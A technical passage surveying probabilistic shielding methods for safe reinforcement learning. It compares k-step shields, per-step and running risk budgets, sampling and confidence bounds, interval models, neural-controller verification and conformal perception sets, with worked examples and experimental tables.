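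The program can also build the shield while the agent is in use, but only between runs. If it enlarged the shield during a run, an agent that reached s₁ could get permission for the bad action there, and an agent that started with the same shield but reached s₂ could get permission for the bad action in s₂. Each enlarged shield would be safe, but the overall risk would be 1.

### How the shields performed

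Heck and colleagues tested their shields on models of a slippery corridor, a battery-powered device and two drone deliveries. The models range from 15 to about 87,000 states. They used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. In all four models, some policy has no risk.

The table compares the classical shield, a local shield that allows a fixed increase over the smallest lifetime risk, and a shield built from a log. Each cell gives the probability of failure and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

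| Model and agent | ν | Failure without a shield | Classical | Local | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% |
| Battery, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% |
| Small drone map, random | 0.05 | 0.962 | 0; 72% | 0.052; 84% | 0; 72% |
| Small drone map, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% |
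| Large drone map, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% |

The local shield's results vary widely. It cut the random agent's failure probability on the small drone map from 0.962 to 0.052. For the greedy agent with the battery, it blocked nothing because each increase in risk was small enough to pass on its own. That agent failed as often as before, almost ten times more often than ν permits.

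The shields built from a log met every threshold in the table and usually allowed more actions than the classical shield, though not for the random agent. They need more computation. On the small drone map, the version that grows between runs handled about 700 decisions per second, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield, and used about 430 megabytes of extra memory instead of two. In most cases, about 40,000 steps of data brought the share of allowed actions close to its maximum. A version that ignored the history was often much stricter, allowing 24% of the greedy agent's actions on the small drone map instead of 66%.

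### Giving each step its own budget

Another way to limit the total risk is to divide it among the steps in advance. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses one policy to pursue the task and a backup policy to try to stay safe. At step t, the shield lets the task policy act if the lifetime risk would be below that step's budget, εₜ, with the backup policy taking over afterwards. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The budgets ε₀, ε₁, … must add up to at most ε, the total risk the designer accepts.

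According to their theorem, the total risk is then at most ε if the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε. But the proof leaves out the risk from the backup policy's actions. Suppose ε = 0.12, each of the first three steps has a budget of 0.04, and G has an extra action that leads to B with probability 0.03 and otherwise back to G. The backup policy leaves A, crosses and stays in G.

In A and C, every action has a risk of at least 0.1, so the backup policy acts and reaches B with probability 0.1. If the agent reaches G, the extra action is within the third budget, so the shield allows it. The total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.127, which exceeds 0.12.

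The correct bound is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the budgets. A task policy action at step t raises the backup policy's remaining risk by less than εₜ, and a backup policy action leaves it unchanged on average. A designer can restore the guarantee by choosing budgets that add up to ε minus the backup policy's initial risk, which is 0.02 in this case. If the backup policy has no risk, the original theorem is correct.

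Fixed budgets can make a shield very strict. Spreading a total of 0.15 evenly over 100 steps gives each step a budget of 0.0015, far below the 0.109 risk of waiting once in A and then leaving. For systems that run forever, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest budgets proportional to 1/n² at step n. The largest is about 61% of the total, or 0.091, which is still below 0.109, so the shield blocks the first wait.

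They therefore also describe a running budget. It would be wrong to subtract the whole 0.109 after each wait, because most of this is the risk of the crossing, which the agent takes only once. The shield instead subtracts the immediate risk of 0.01 and divides the remainder by the probability of surviving the step:

(0.15 − 0.01)/0.99 ≈ 0.1414.

The agent can then wait five times. After that, its budget of 0.1062 is enough for leaving but not for another wait.

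RECREG can check a limited number of steps ahead if the model guarantees that any risk above the budget shows up within those steps. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a car that is closer to an obstacle than its minimum stopping distance, so any collision will happen soon.

### Carrying the remaining risk in the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the remaining allowance part of the state. An agent is then in a pair (s, q), where q is the largest lifetime risk it may still have. It starts with q equal to the total. With each action it also chooses a value of q for every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

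- The average of the new values, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current q.
- No new value is below the smallest lifetime risk in that state.

These rules resemble the local conditions for Continuing PCTL, which track the chance of staying safe. In the running example with a total of 0.15, B must have value 1, so each wait reduces the amount left for A.

| Waits so far | Remaining allowance in A |
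|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1500 |
| 1 | 0.1414 |
| 2 | 0.1327 |
| 3 | 0.1240 |
| 4 | 0.1151 |
| 5 | 0.1062 |

A sixth wait would lower the allowance to 0.0972, which is below 0.1, the smallest lifetime risk in A, so the agent cannot wait a sixth time with certainty. It can still do so with some probability. If it waits once more with probability x before leaving, its risk is 0.1 + 0.009x, so x can be at most about 0.69. At that maximum, the total risk is exactly 0.15.

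This method also handles the five-state example. The agent starts with an allowance of 0.5 and can assign an allowance of 1 to s₁ and 0 to s₂, or the reverse. It has to decide before it knows which state comes next, so the shield no longer needs an assumption about what the agent would do on the other path.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the enlarged model stays within the total, so the agent is safe from the beginning of training. They also prove that if the program has the exact smallest lifetime risks, the best policy in the enlarged model is the best among all policies that meet the requirement. In practice, the program uses upper bounds from interval iteration. Ordinary value iteration gives lower bounds, which could lead the shield to assign a state less risk than the state unavoidably has.

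The drawback is a much larger learning problem, because the agent has to choose q for every next state, and q can be any number in a range. In an experiment where an agent had to cross a bridge over lava, learning was much slower than without a shield, since the agent had to find a safe detour. The method still worked for a version of Pacman whose safety model had more than 100,000 states.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared this method with theirs, giving both programs the correct transition probabilities. Each cell shows the average reward and the measured probability of staying safe.

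| Task | Required safety | RECREG | Remaining risk in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4; 0.951 | −26.0; 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000; 1.000 | 0.933; 0.978 |
| Grid with bombs | 0.99 | 26.3; 0.997 | 19.0; 0.985 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995; 0.997 | 0.966; 0.993 |

RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks, although only the other method is proven to preserve the best policy under the total limit. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute RECREG's higher reward to the large number of choices the other method's agent has to make. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety in one task, but within the margin of error.

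Both methods need a good estimate of the risk after each action. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) carries a budget in the state without a model of the environment, using a neural network to estimate future costs. Its guarantee is weaker, since it limits only the expected discounted cost. If the estimates are wrong by at most Δ and the discount factor for costs is γ, that cost can exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of 2, while the budgets in the experiments were 5 and 10.

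The proof that PROSH preserves the best policy covers only deterministic environments. In a task where a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, PROSH earned less reward than two established learning algorithms, but those algorithms exceeded the cost limit more often.

### Checking the whole mission once

If the length of a mission is known, an engineer can avoid repeated risk allowances by computing the risk of a complete policy before the start. Suppose the mission takes 100 steps and the acceptable risk α is 0.15. A policy that waits five times and then leaves passes with a risk of 0.144, but one that waits six times fails with a risk of 0.153. If α is 0.05, no policy passes, because the smallest possible risk over 100 steps is 0.1. The engineer then knows in advance that the task itself is too dangerous, whereas the five-step shield lets the agent start and wait.

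The computation takes 100 passes through the model, which usually takes little compute. The main limitation is that the engineer must know the policy in advance and use it unchanged. An agent that is still learning changes its policy constantly, so every new version needs a new check. The check also does not cover anything that happens after step 100.

A shield that looks ahead to the end of the mission at every step can still allow a risk above α. With α = 0.15, waiting and leaving both pass the check in A no matter how many steps remain, so the agent can wait 98 times, leave and cross, which brings its risk to 0.664. The shield has to reduce the risk allowance as well as the number of steps, as the methods with a running budget do.

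### What k-step shields are good for

Despite its weak guarantee, a k-step shield has practical advantages. Computing the smallest risks takes k − 1 passes through the model, and the shield can then store one value for each state-action pair. It needs neither the history nor the agent's policy, so a team can replace or retrain the agent without changing the shield. For models too large to analyse in advance, Bettina Könighofer and colleagues developed a version that computes the risks between decisions, while the system is running.

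*Automata Learning meets Shielding* illustrates the benefit with experiments in which an agent had to cross slippery grids without falling into pits, in episodes of up to 200 steps. The shield looked only two steps ahead and used a relative threshold of 0.95. The shield had no model at first, so the program built one from the agent's experience and updated it every 1,000 episodes. Each experiment ran 30 times with a shield and 30 times without.

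On the fourth-smallest grid with zigzag paths, shielded agents first reached the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as many. The average reward became positive after about 10,000 episodes with the shield and 15,000 without it. The number of falls dropped as rewards rose. On the two largest zigzag grids, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal reliably after 30,000 episodes. The shield made little difference on the three smallest zigzag grids and hardly any on another type of grid, where the pits were farther from the best paths and agents found safe routes on their own.

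## Estimating the probability when the model is unknown or too large

The exact recursion requires every transition probability and stores a value for every state. For a robot that steers by camera, nobody knows the probabilities, and there are too many states to list. We can still estimate the probability of reaching a bad state within k steps by running the system or a simulator many times from the same state and counting how often this happens.

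The step bound helps here because k steps are always enough to tell whether the event has occurred. Without a bound, it may never be possible to tell for some runs. Under "always wait", 36.6% of runs from A are still in A after 100 steps, and someone who stops them there has to guess how they would have ended.

### How many runs are enough

Fix a policy σ and a starting state s, and write p for the risk pσ(s, k). Each run is then like the toss of a coin that lands on "bad" with probability p. Let p̂ be the share of n independent runs that reach a bad state. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent values between 0 and 1, states that

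probability of |p̂ − p| ≥ ε is at most 2 · e^(−2nε²).

To keep this probability at or below δ, we need 2nε² ≥ ln(2/δ), and therefore

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this bound for the event "no violation within k steps". For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, the bound gives 3.6889/0.0002 ≈ 18,444.4, so 18,445 runs are enough.

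| Error ε | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 |

Reducing the error by a factor of ten requires 100 times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires less than 50% more. The number of runs does not depend on the number of states or on k, although longer runs take longer to simulate.

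Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, so it requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare. If the true risk were 0.1% or more, the probability of n runs without a failure would be at most 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. So 2,995 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 0.1%.

### When the risk is close to the threshold

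An estimate supports the verdict "safe" only if p̂ + ε is below α, and "dangerous" only if p̂ − ε is at least α. Otherwise the estimate is inconclusive. Since p̂ can differ from p by up to ε, a verdict is guaranteed only if ε is less than half the distance between p and α.

With k = 5 and α = 0.05, an agent that leaves A at once has a risk of 0.1, far enough above the threshold that about 3,000 runs are enough to show with 95% confidence that A is dangerous under this policy. An agent that always waits has a risk of 0.0490, only 0.00099 below the threshold, so the same calculation requires about 7.5 million runs. In C with α = 0.1, the risk equals the threshold exactly, so no number of runs guarantees a verdict.

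### Sampling measures one policy

Simulating a run requires choosing an action at every step, so the result estimates the risk under the policy used to choose them. Simulating "always wait" gives about 0.0490, which is neither the smallest risk in A (0.0394) nor the largest (0.1267).

Estimating the transition probabilities and computing the extremes from them is usually better than simulating every plan and comparing the results. Simulating every plan is feasible for the six plans in A. Each estimate then needs a higher confidence so that all six are correct together with 95% confidence, and replacing δ by δ/6 raises the number of runs per plan to 27,404. However, the model with ten states, two actions and 20 steps has 2²⁰⁰ plans, which is too many to simulate.

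The runs must also be a random sample of what the policy does. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives an example in which they are not. In apprenticeship learning, a program infers from an expert's behavior which rewards the expert seems to pursue, then learns a policy that earns them. In this example, the agent must cross an 8 × 8 grid with two unsafe regions, and it moves at random in 20% of steps.

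The expert's policy enters an unsafe region within 64 steps with probability 24.6%. But all 10,000 demonstrations are successful, as is common when people show how to do a task. Treating them as a random sample and applying Hoeffding's inequality would put the expert's risk below 1.4% with 95% confidence. The learning program cannot infer from these demonstrations that the unsafe regions matter, and its policy enters them far more often than the expert's does.

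| Policy | Probability of entering an unsafe region within 64 steps |
|---|---|
| The expert's policy | 24.6% |
| Ordinary apprenticeship learning | 82.6% |
| Zhou and Li's method with a limit of 20% | 19.0% |
| Zhou and Li's method with a limit of 5% | 4.2% |

Zhou and Li add a model checker to the learning loop. Whenever the learner proposes a policy, the checker computes its 64-step risk and, if the risk is too high, returns a counterexample. The learner then looks for rewards that keep its policy close to the demonstrations and far from the paths in the counterexample. These paths give the learner examples of failure, which the expert's demonstrations lack, but computing them requires a model of the grid.

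### Risk, confidence and the error of the model

A report such as "the risk is below 5%, with 95% confidence" contains two unrelated percentages, so high confidence does not imply low risk. The 5% is the threshold α on the system's risk, meaning that fewer than one run in 20 reaches a bad state within k steps. The 95% is 1 − δ, which measures how reliable the estimation method is. If many teams repeated the whole experiment, at least 95% of them would get an estimate within ε of the true probability.

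Confidence that all the estimates are accurate also falls as a program makes more of them. With δ = 0.05, up to five out of 100 checks will on average be off by more than ε. To have 95% confidence in all 100, the program can use δ = 0.0005 for each, which takes 41,471 runs per check at ε = 0.01. Separately, the risk itself accumulates when a shield allows α again at every step.

If the runs come from a simulator, the model's error is a third quantity to consider. Suppose a simulator of the running example gives each wait a risk of 0.5% instead of 1%. The simulated five-step risk of "always wait" is then 0.0248, while the true risk is 0.0490. With 18,445 runs, a team would probably get an estimate near 0.0248 and conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.05. More runs would only bring the estimate closer to 0.0248.

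A small error in each step can add up. Let η be the largest one-step error of the model, measured by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real system give to any set of next states. In the example, η is 0.005. Let e(t) be the corresponding distance after t steps. The next step adds at most η, and carrying the earlier difference forward cannot enlarge it, so

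e(t + 1) ≤ e(t) + η, and therefore e(k) ≤ k · η.

If bad states are absorbing, the k-step risks in the model and in reality also differ by at most k · η. In the example, the limit for five steps is 0.025, and the actual difference is 0.0243. For 100 steps, the limit is 0.5, and the actual difference is 0.240, because the true risk is 0.634 and the simulated risk is 0.394. At k = 200 the limit reaches 1, so it no longer restricts the difference.

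An estimate from a learned simulator therefore has to allow for both kinds of error. One can give each of them half of ε, which requires

n ≥ 2 · ln(2/δ) / ε² and η ≤ ε/(2k).

Goodall and Belardinelli give the same number of runs but allow a one-step error of ε/k. Over k steps, this error can add up to nearly ε, which leaves too little of ε for the sampling error.

Goodall and Belardinelli also calculate how often a program must try each action to learn the probabilities by counting. The bound grows with the square of the number of states. For k = 5 and ε = 0.01 in the running example, η has to be at most 0.001, and the formula gives roughly 100 million tries of each action in each state. They call the dependence on the number of states unwieldy and note that if only a few next states are possible, their number can replace the total number of states.

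### Sampling from a learned world model

Approximate model-based shielding is Goodall and Belardinelli's method for agents whose environment nobody has modelled. It needs labels that mark violations, but not transition probabilities. The agent trains a world model, which is a neural network that predicts the result of each action, as well as a task policy and a backup policy like those in RECREG.

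Whenever the task policy proposes an action, the shield simulates 512 continuations in the world model. It accepts the action if the share of safe continuations is at least 1 − α + ε, and otherwise lets the backup policy act. If this share is within ε of the true probability of staying safe, the margin ε ensures that the true probability is at least 1 − α for any accepted action.

In the experiments, α was 0.1 and ε was 0.09, so at least 99% of the continuations had to be safe, and the shield rejected an action if more than five of the 512 failed. A policy with a true risk of 5%, half the allowed risk, would fail in about 26 of them and almost never pass. With 512 samples, the formal confidence is 99.95% for a perfect model, but only about 75% if half of ε has to cover model error. The one-step error would also have to be at most 0.0015, because the shield looks 30 steps ahead. Goodall and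 Belardinelli train the world model to reduce this error, but only hope that it becomes small enough for their theorems to apply.

The simulated runs stop after 15 steps. Another pair of neural networks, called safety critics, estimates what would happen from there to step 30. This saves time and keeps the world model's errors from growing further. However, a 15-step run does not determine whether a 30-step event occurs, and Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the critics' errors.

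All continuations follow the task policy, so the shield measures the risk under that policy, not the smallest possible risk. Suppose the task policy in A is "wait once, then leave", with k = 5 and α = 0.05. Its risk is 0.109, so the shield rejects the first wait, even though waiting and then acting as safely as possible has a risk of only 0.0394.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on five Atari games, each with its own safety rule, such as not hitting another car. They compared it with the same learning algorithm, DreamerV3, without a shield and with a penalty for violations. The table gives the total number of violations during 10 million steps of training.

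| Game | No shield | Penalty | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield did best in every row, and the best scores with it were about as high as those without it, or higher. But in Enduro, an older algorithm with no safety mechanism had only 108,000 violations. Each number comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The totals also include the early stages of training, when the world model and the backup policy have learned very little and offer hardly any protection.

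*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extends the sampling bounds to continuous states and actions. When Goodall and Belardinelli applied the original shield to simulated robots, the results varied widely. They suspect this happened because the task policy keeps steering the robot towards a shortcut through a hazard while the backup policy keeps braking, so the robot never takes the safe detour. Penalising the task policy for unsafe plans made learning more stable.

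ProbGuard, a system from 2025, also uses a learned model, in this case for agents built on language models. It learns a Markov chain from the agent's traces and warns when the predicted risk passes a threshold. A Markov chain has no choice of actions, so the prediction applies only to the agent that produced the traces. A company that replaces the language model changes the policy and needs new traces, whereas Baheri and Wei's bound for all agents behind a filter would still hold.

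### Ranges in place of probabilities

In an interval MDP, each transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single value. A model checker can compute the risk for the worst values in these ranges. The result covers every policy, so it also bounds the smallest and largest risks, which plain sampling does not.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build such a model from a fixed set of recorded runs. If the data contain N cases of an action in a state, the range for each of its outcomes extends from the estimated probability by

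√(ln(2/δ′) / (2N))

in both directions, up to the limits of 0 and 1. This is Hoeffding's inequality solved for the error. Here δ′ is δ divided by the number of uncertain transitions, so that all ranges together contain the true probabilities with confidence 1 − δ.

The running example has four uncertain transitions, two for waiting and two for crossing. Suppose the data contain 10,000 waits, of which 100 failed, and 10,000 crossings, of which 1,000 failed. With 95% confidence overall, each range extends about 0.016 on either side of the estimate. The risk of failure is then between almost 0 and 0.026 for a wait and between 0.084 and 0.116 for a crossing.

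In the worst case, the smallest five-step risk in A is 1 − (1 − 0.0259)⁴ ≈ 0.0998. A shield that uses the worst case with α = 0.05 therefore rejects both waiting and leaving, although the true value for waiting is 0.0394. Waiting would pass only after about 338,000 recorded waits with the same share of failures.

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, every action the shield allows meets the risk threshold in the real MDP if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The proof assumes that every state has at least one action that passes the shield's test. Where none does, the shield in practice allows the action closest to the threshold and any others within a small margin of it, and the guarantee does not cover them. Their requirement is that the agent reach a target before any unsafe state, with no step limit. In three of their four experiments, the threshold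 was 0.2 and δ was 0.1, so with 90% confidence every action that passed had a risk of at most 20%. In the fourth, a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of 1,000 repetitions with a shield earned more reward than the average repetition without one.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compares shields built directly from estimated probabilities with shields that assume the worst case within 95% confidence ranges, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per action. Shields built from the estimates alone often missed the required level of safety when there were few or moderately many samples. The worst-case shields met it but earned less reward, and in one environment they could not be built from the smallest samples. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so a single measurement of safety is very uncertain, though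 the plots average the results over three training runs.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact distribution of the number of failures and are narrower than Hoeffding's when failures are rare. For 100 failures in 10,000 waits, the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.013, compared with 0.026 for Hoeffding's. Neither method can prove that a transition absent from the data is impossible. The program must be given the transitions that exist in advance, or rely on an assumption that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

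### Updating the shield during learning

When an agent starts without data, assuming the worst case makes all actions look dangerous at first, and a strict shield would prevent the agent from collecting the data that could show otherwise. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) updates the ranges and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The program is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities.

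The shield allows an action if the worst-case risk within 100 steps is at most 5%. If none qualifies, it allows the actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. In 5% of steps, the agent ignores the shield and picks at random from all actions. This reduces safety somewhat, but without it the agent stopped exploring in some environments once the shield had accepted one route.

By default, Brorholt and colleagues use ranges that narrow faster than Hoeffding's but have no guarantee for a finite amount of data. They found that assuming the worst case did not always produce the safer policy. A risky route that the agent has often taken can have a lower worst-case risk than a safer one it has hardly tried, in which case the shield keeps the agent on the risky route.

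The length of the look-ahead made a large difference in two of the five environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between two roads that each take 100 steps. One is safe, and the other gives more reward but carries a risk at each step of slipping into an unsafe state. In "gravity", the agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must not fall into it. Each table cell gives the average reward and the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy, over 100 repetitions.

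| Look-ahead in steps | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57; 40.1% | 24.61; 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57; 40.1% | 22.16; 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57; 40.1% | 13.55; 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12; 0.0% | 8.27; 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12; 0.0% | 1.24; 1.5% |

At the crossroads, the agent took the risky road with every look-ahead up to 75 steps and the safe one with look-aheads of 100 steps or more. In "gravity", safety improves gradually as the look-ahead grows, but the agent loses most of its reward. Better data cannot replace a longer look-ahead, because even exact probabilities cover only the steps that the shield checks.

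### Neural controllers over a region of starting states

Sampling estimates the risk from one starting state. A pendulum can start at infinitely many angles and speeds, and a safe result for one of them does not prove that nearby states are safe. Bacci and Parker avoid sampling by computing one upper bound on the risk for each box of states.

To do this, their program has to determine which action the neural network chooses everywhere in a box. For each action, it adds a final layer whose output is negative exactly when the network chooses that action. It then computes lower and upper bounds on this output over the box. If both are negative, the network always chooses the action there, and if both are positive, it never does. Otherwise the program splits the box in two and repeats the check. After finding the action, it calculates a box that is certain to contain all the resulting states,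 and repeats the process until it has covered k steps.

In the experiments, each action had a 20% chance of executing twice. For k = 7, the pendulum's MDP had up to 160,000 states, and the computation took about 50 minutes. The MDP for a cart with a pole on it had up to 75,000 states, and the computation took about 30 minutes. Cutting the riskiest boxes into smaller ones 50 times enlarged the pendulum's MDP to about 225,000 states and revealed more safe regions.

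These bounds hold with certainty, so there is no δ. But the method requires exact knowledge of the physics and of how often faults occur, and it reached only seven steps. Simulation can handle much longer runs, but it would need a separate estimate for every starting state.

### Agents that misperceive their state

A shield can also fail because the agent is wrong about which state it is in. If a camera system reports A while the agent is really in C, correct probabilities for A don't help. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) lets the perception system report a set of possible states instead of a single one. The shield then allows an action only if the action is allowed in every state in the set.

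Conformal prediction determines how large the sets must be. The team runs the perception network on images whose true states it knows and records the probability the network assigns to each true state. The team then chooses a cut-off low enough that the true state's probability reaches it in, for instance, at least 95% of cases. For a new image, the set contains every state whose probability reaches the cut-off. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the images used to choose the cut-off, the set contains the true state with probability at least 95%.

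Larger sets are more likely to contain the true state but leave the agent fewer allowed actions. With k = 5 and α = 0.05, the shield allows the agent to wait in A but allows no action in C. An agent that cannot tell A from C therefore has no allowed action and gets stuck.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that stands in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. They divided its position and direction into 15 states and collected 5,500 images. The shield required a 70%, 80% or 90% chance of staying safe over the next five steps. The sets had to contain the true state with a probability of 95%, 99% or 99.5%. The team then used PRISM to compute how often the robot failed or got stuck in up to 30 steps.

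The sets generally reduced failures compared with a shield that relied on a single estimate. At the 95% level, the robot seldom got stuck, and in some settings it completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. At higher levels it failed less often, but largely because it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs. To make the calculation possible, the researchers replaced the camera with a table of how often each set occurred in the test images. The table was based on an average of only about 55 images per state, so the computed probabilities are rough estimates.

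A system with a 95% chance of being right about one image is also much less reliable over a whole run. Over 30 images, it would miss the true state 1.5 times on average. If the misses were independent, the chance of having none would be only 21%. With a 99.5% chance of being right about each image, it would be 86%.

The guarantee for a single image can also fail. The shield changes where the robot goes, so the images it sees in operation no longer come from the same distribution as the test images. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield switched on, adjusting the cut-off and repeating, but they have not yet proved that this works. Their theorem on the total risk over a run assumes that perception is perfect and that the agent never gets stuck.
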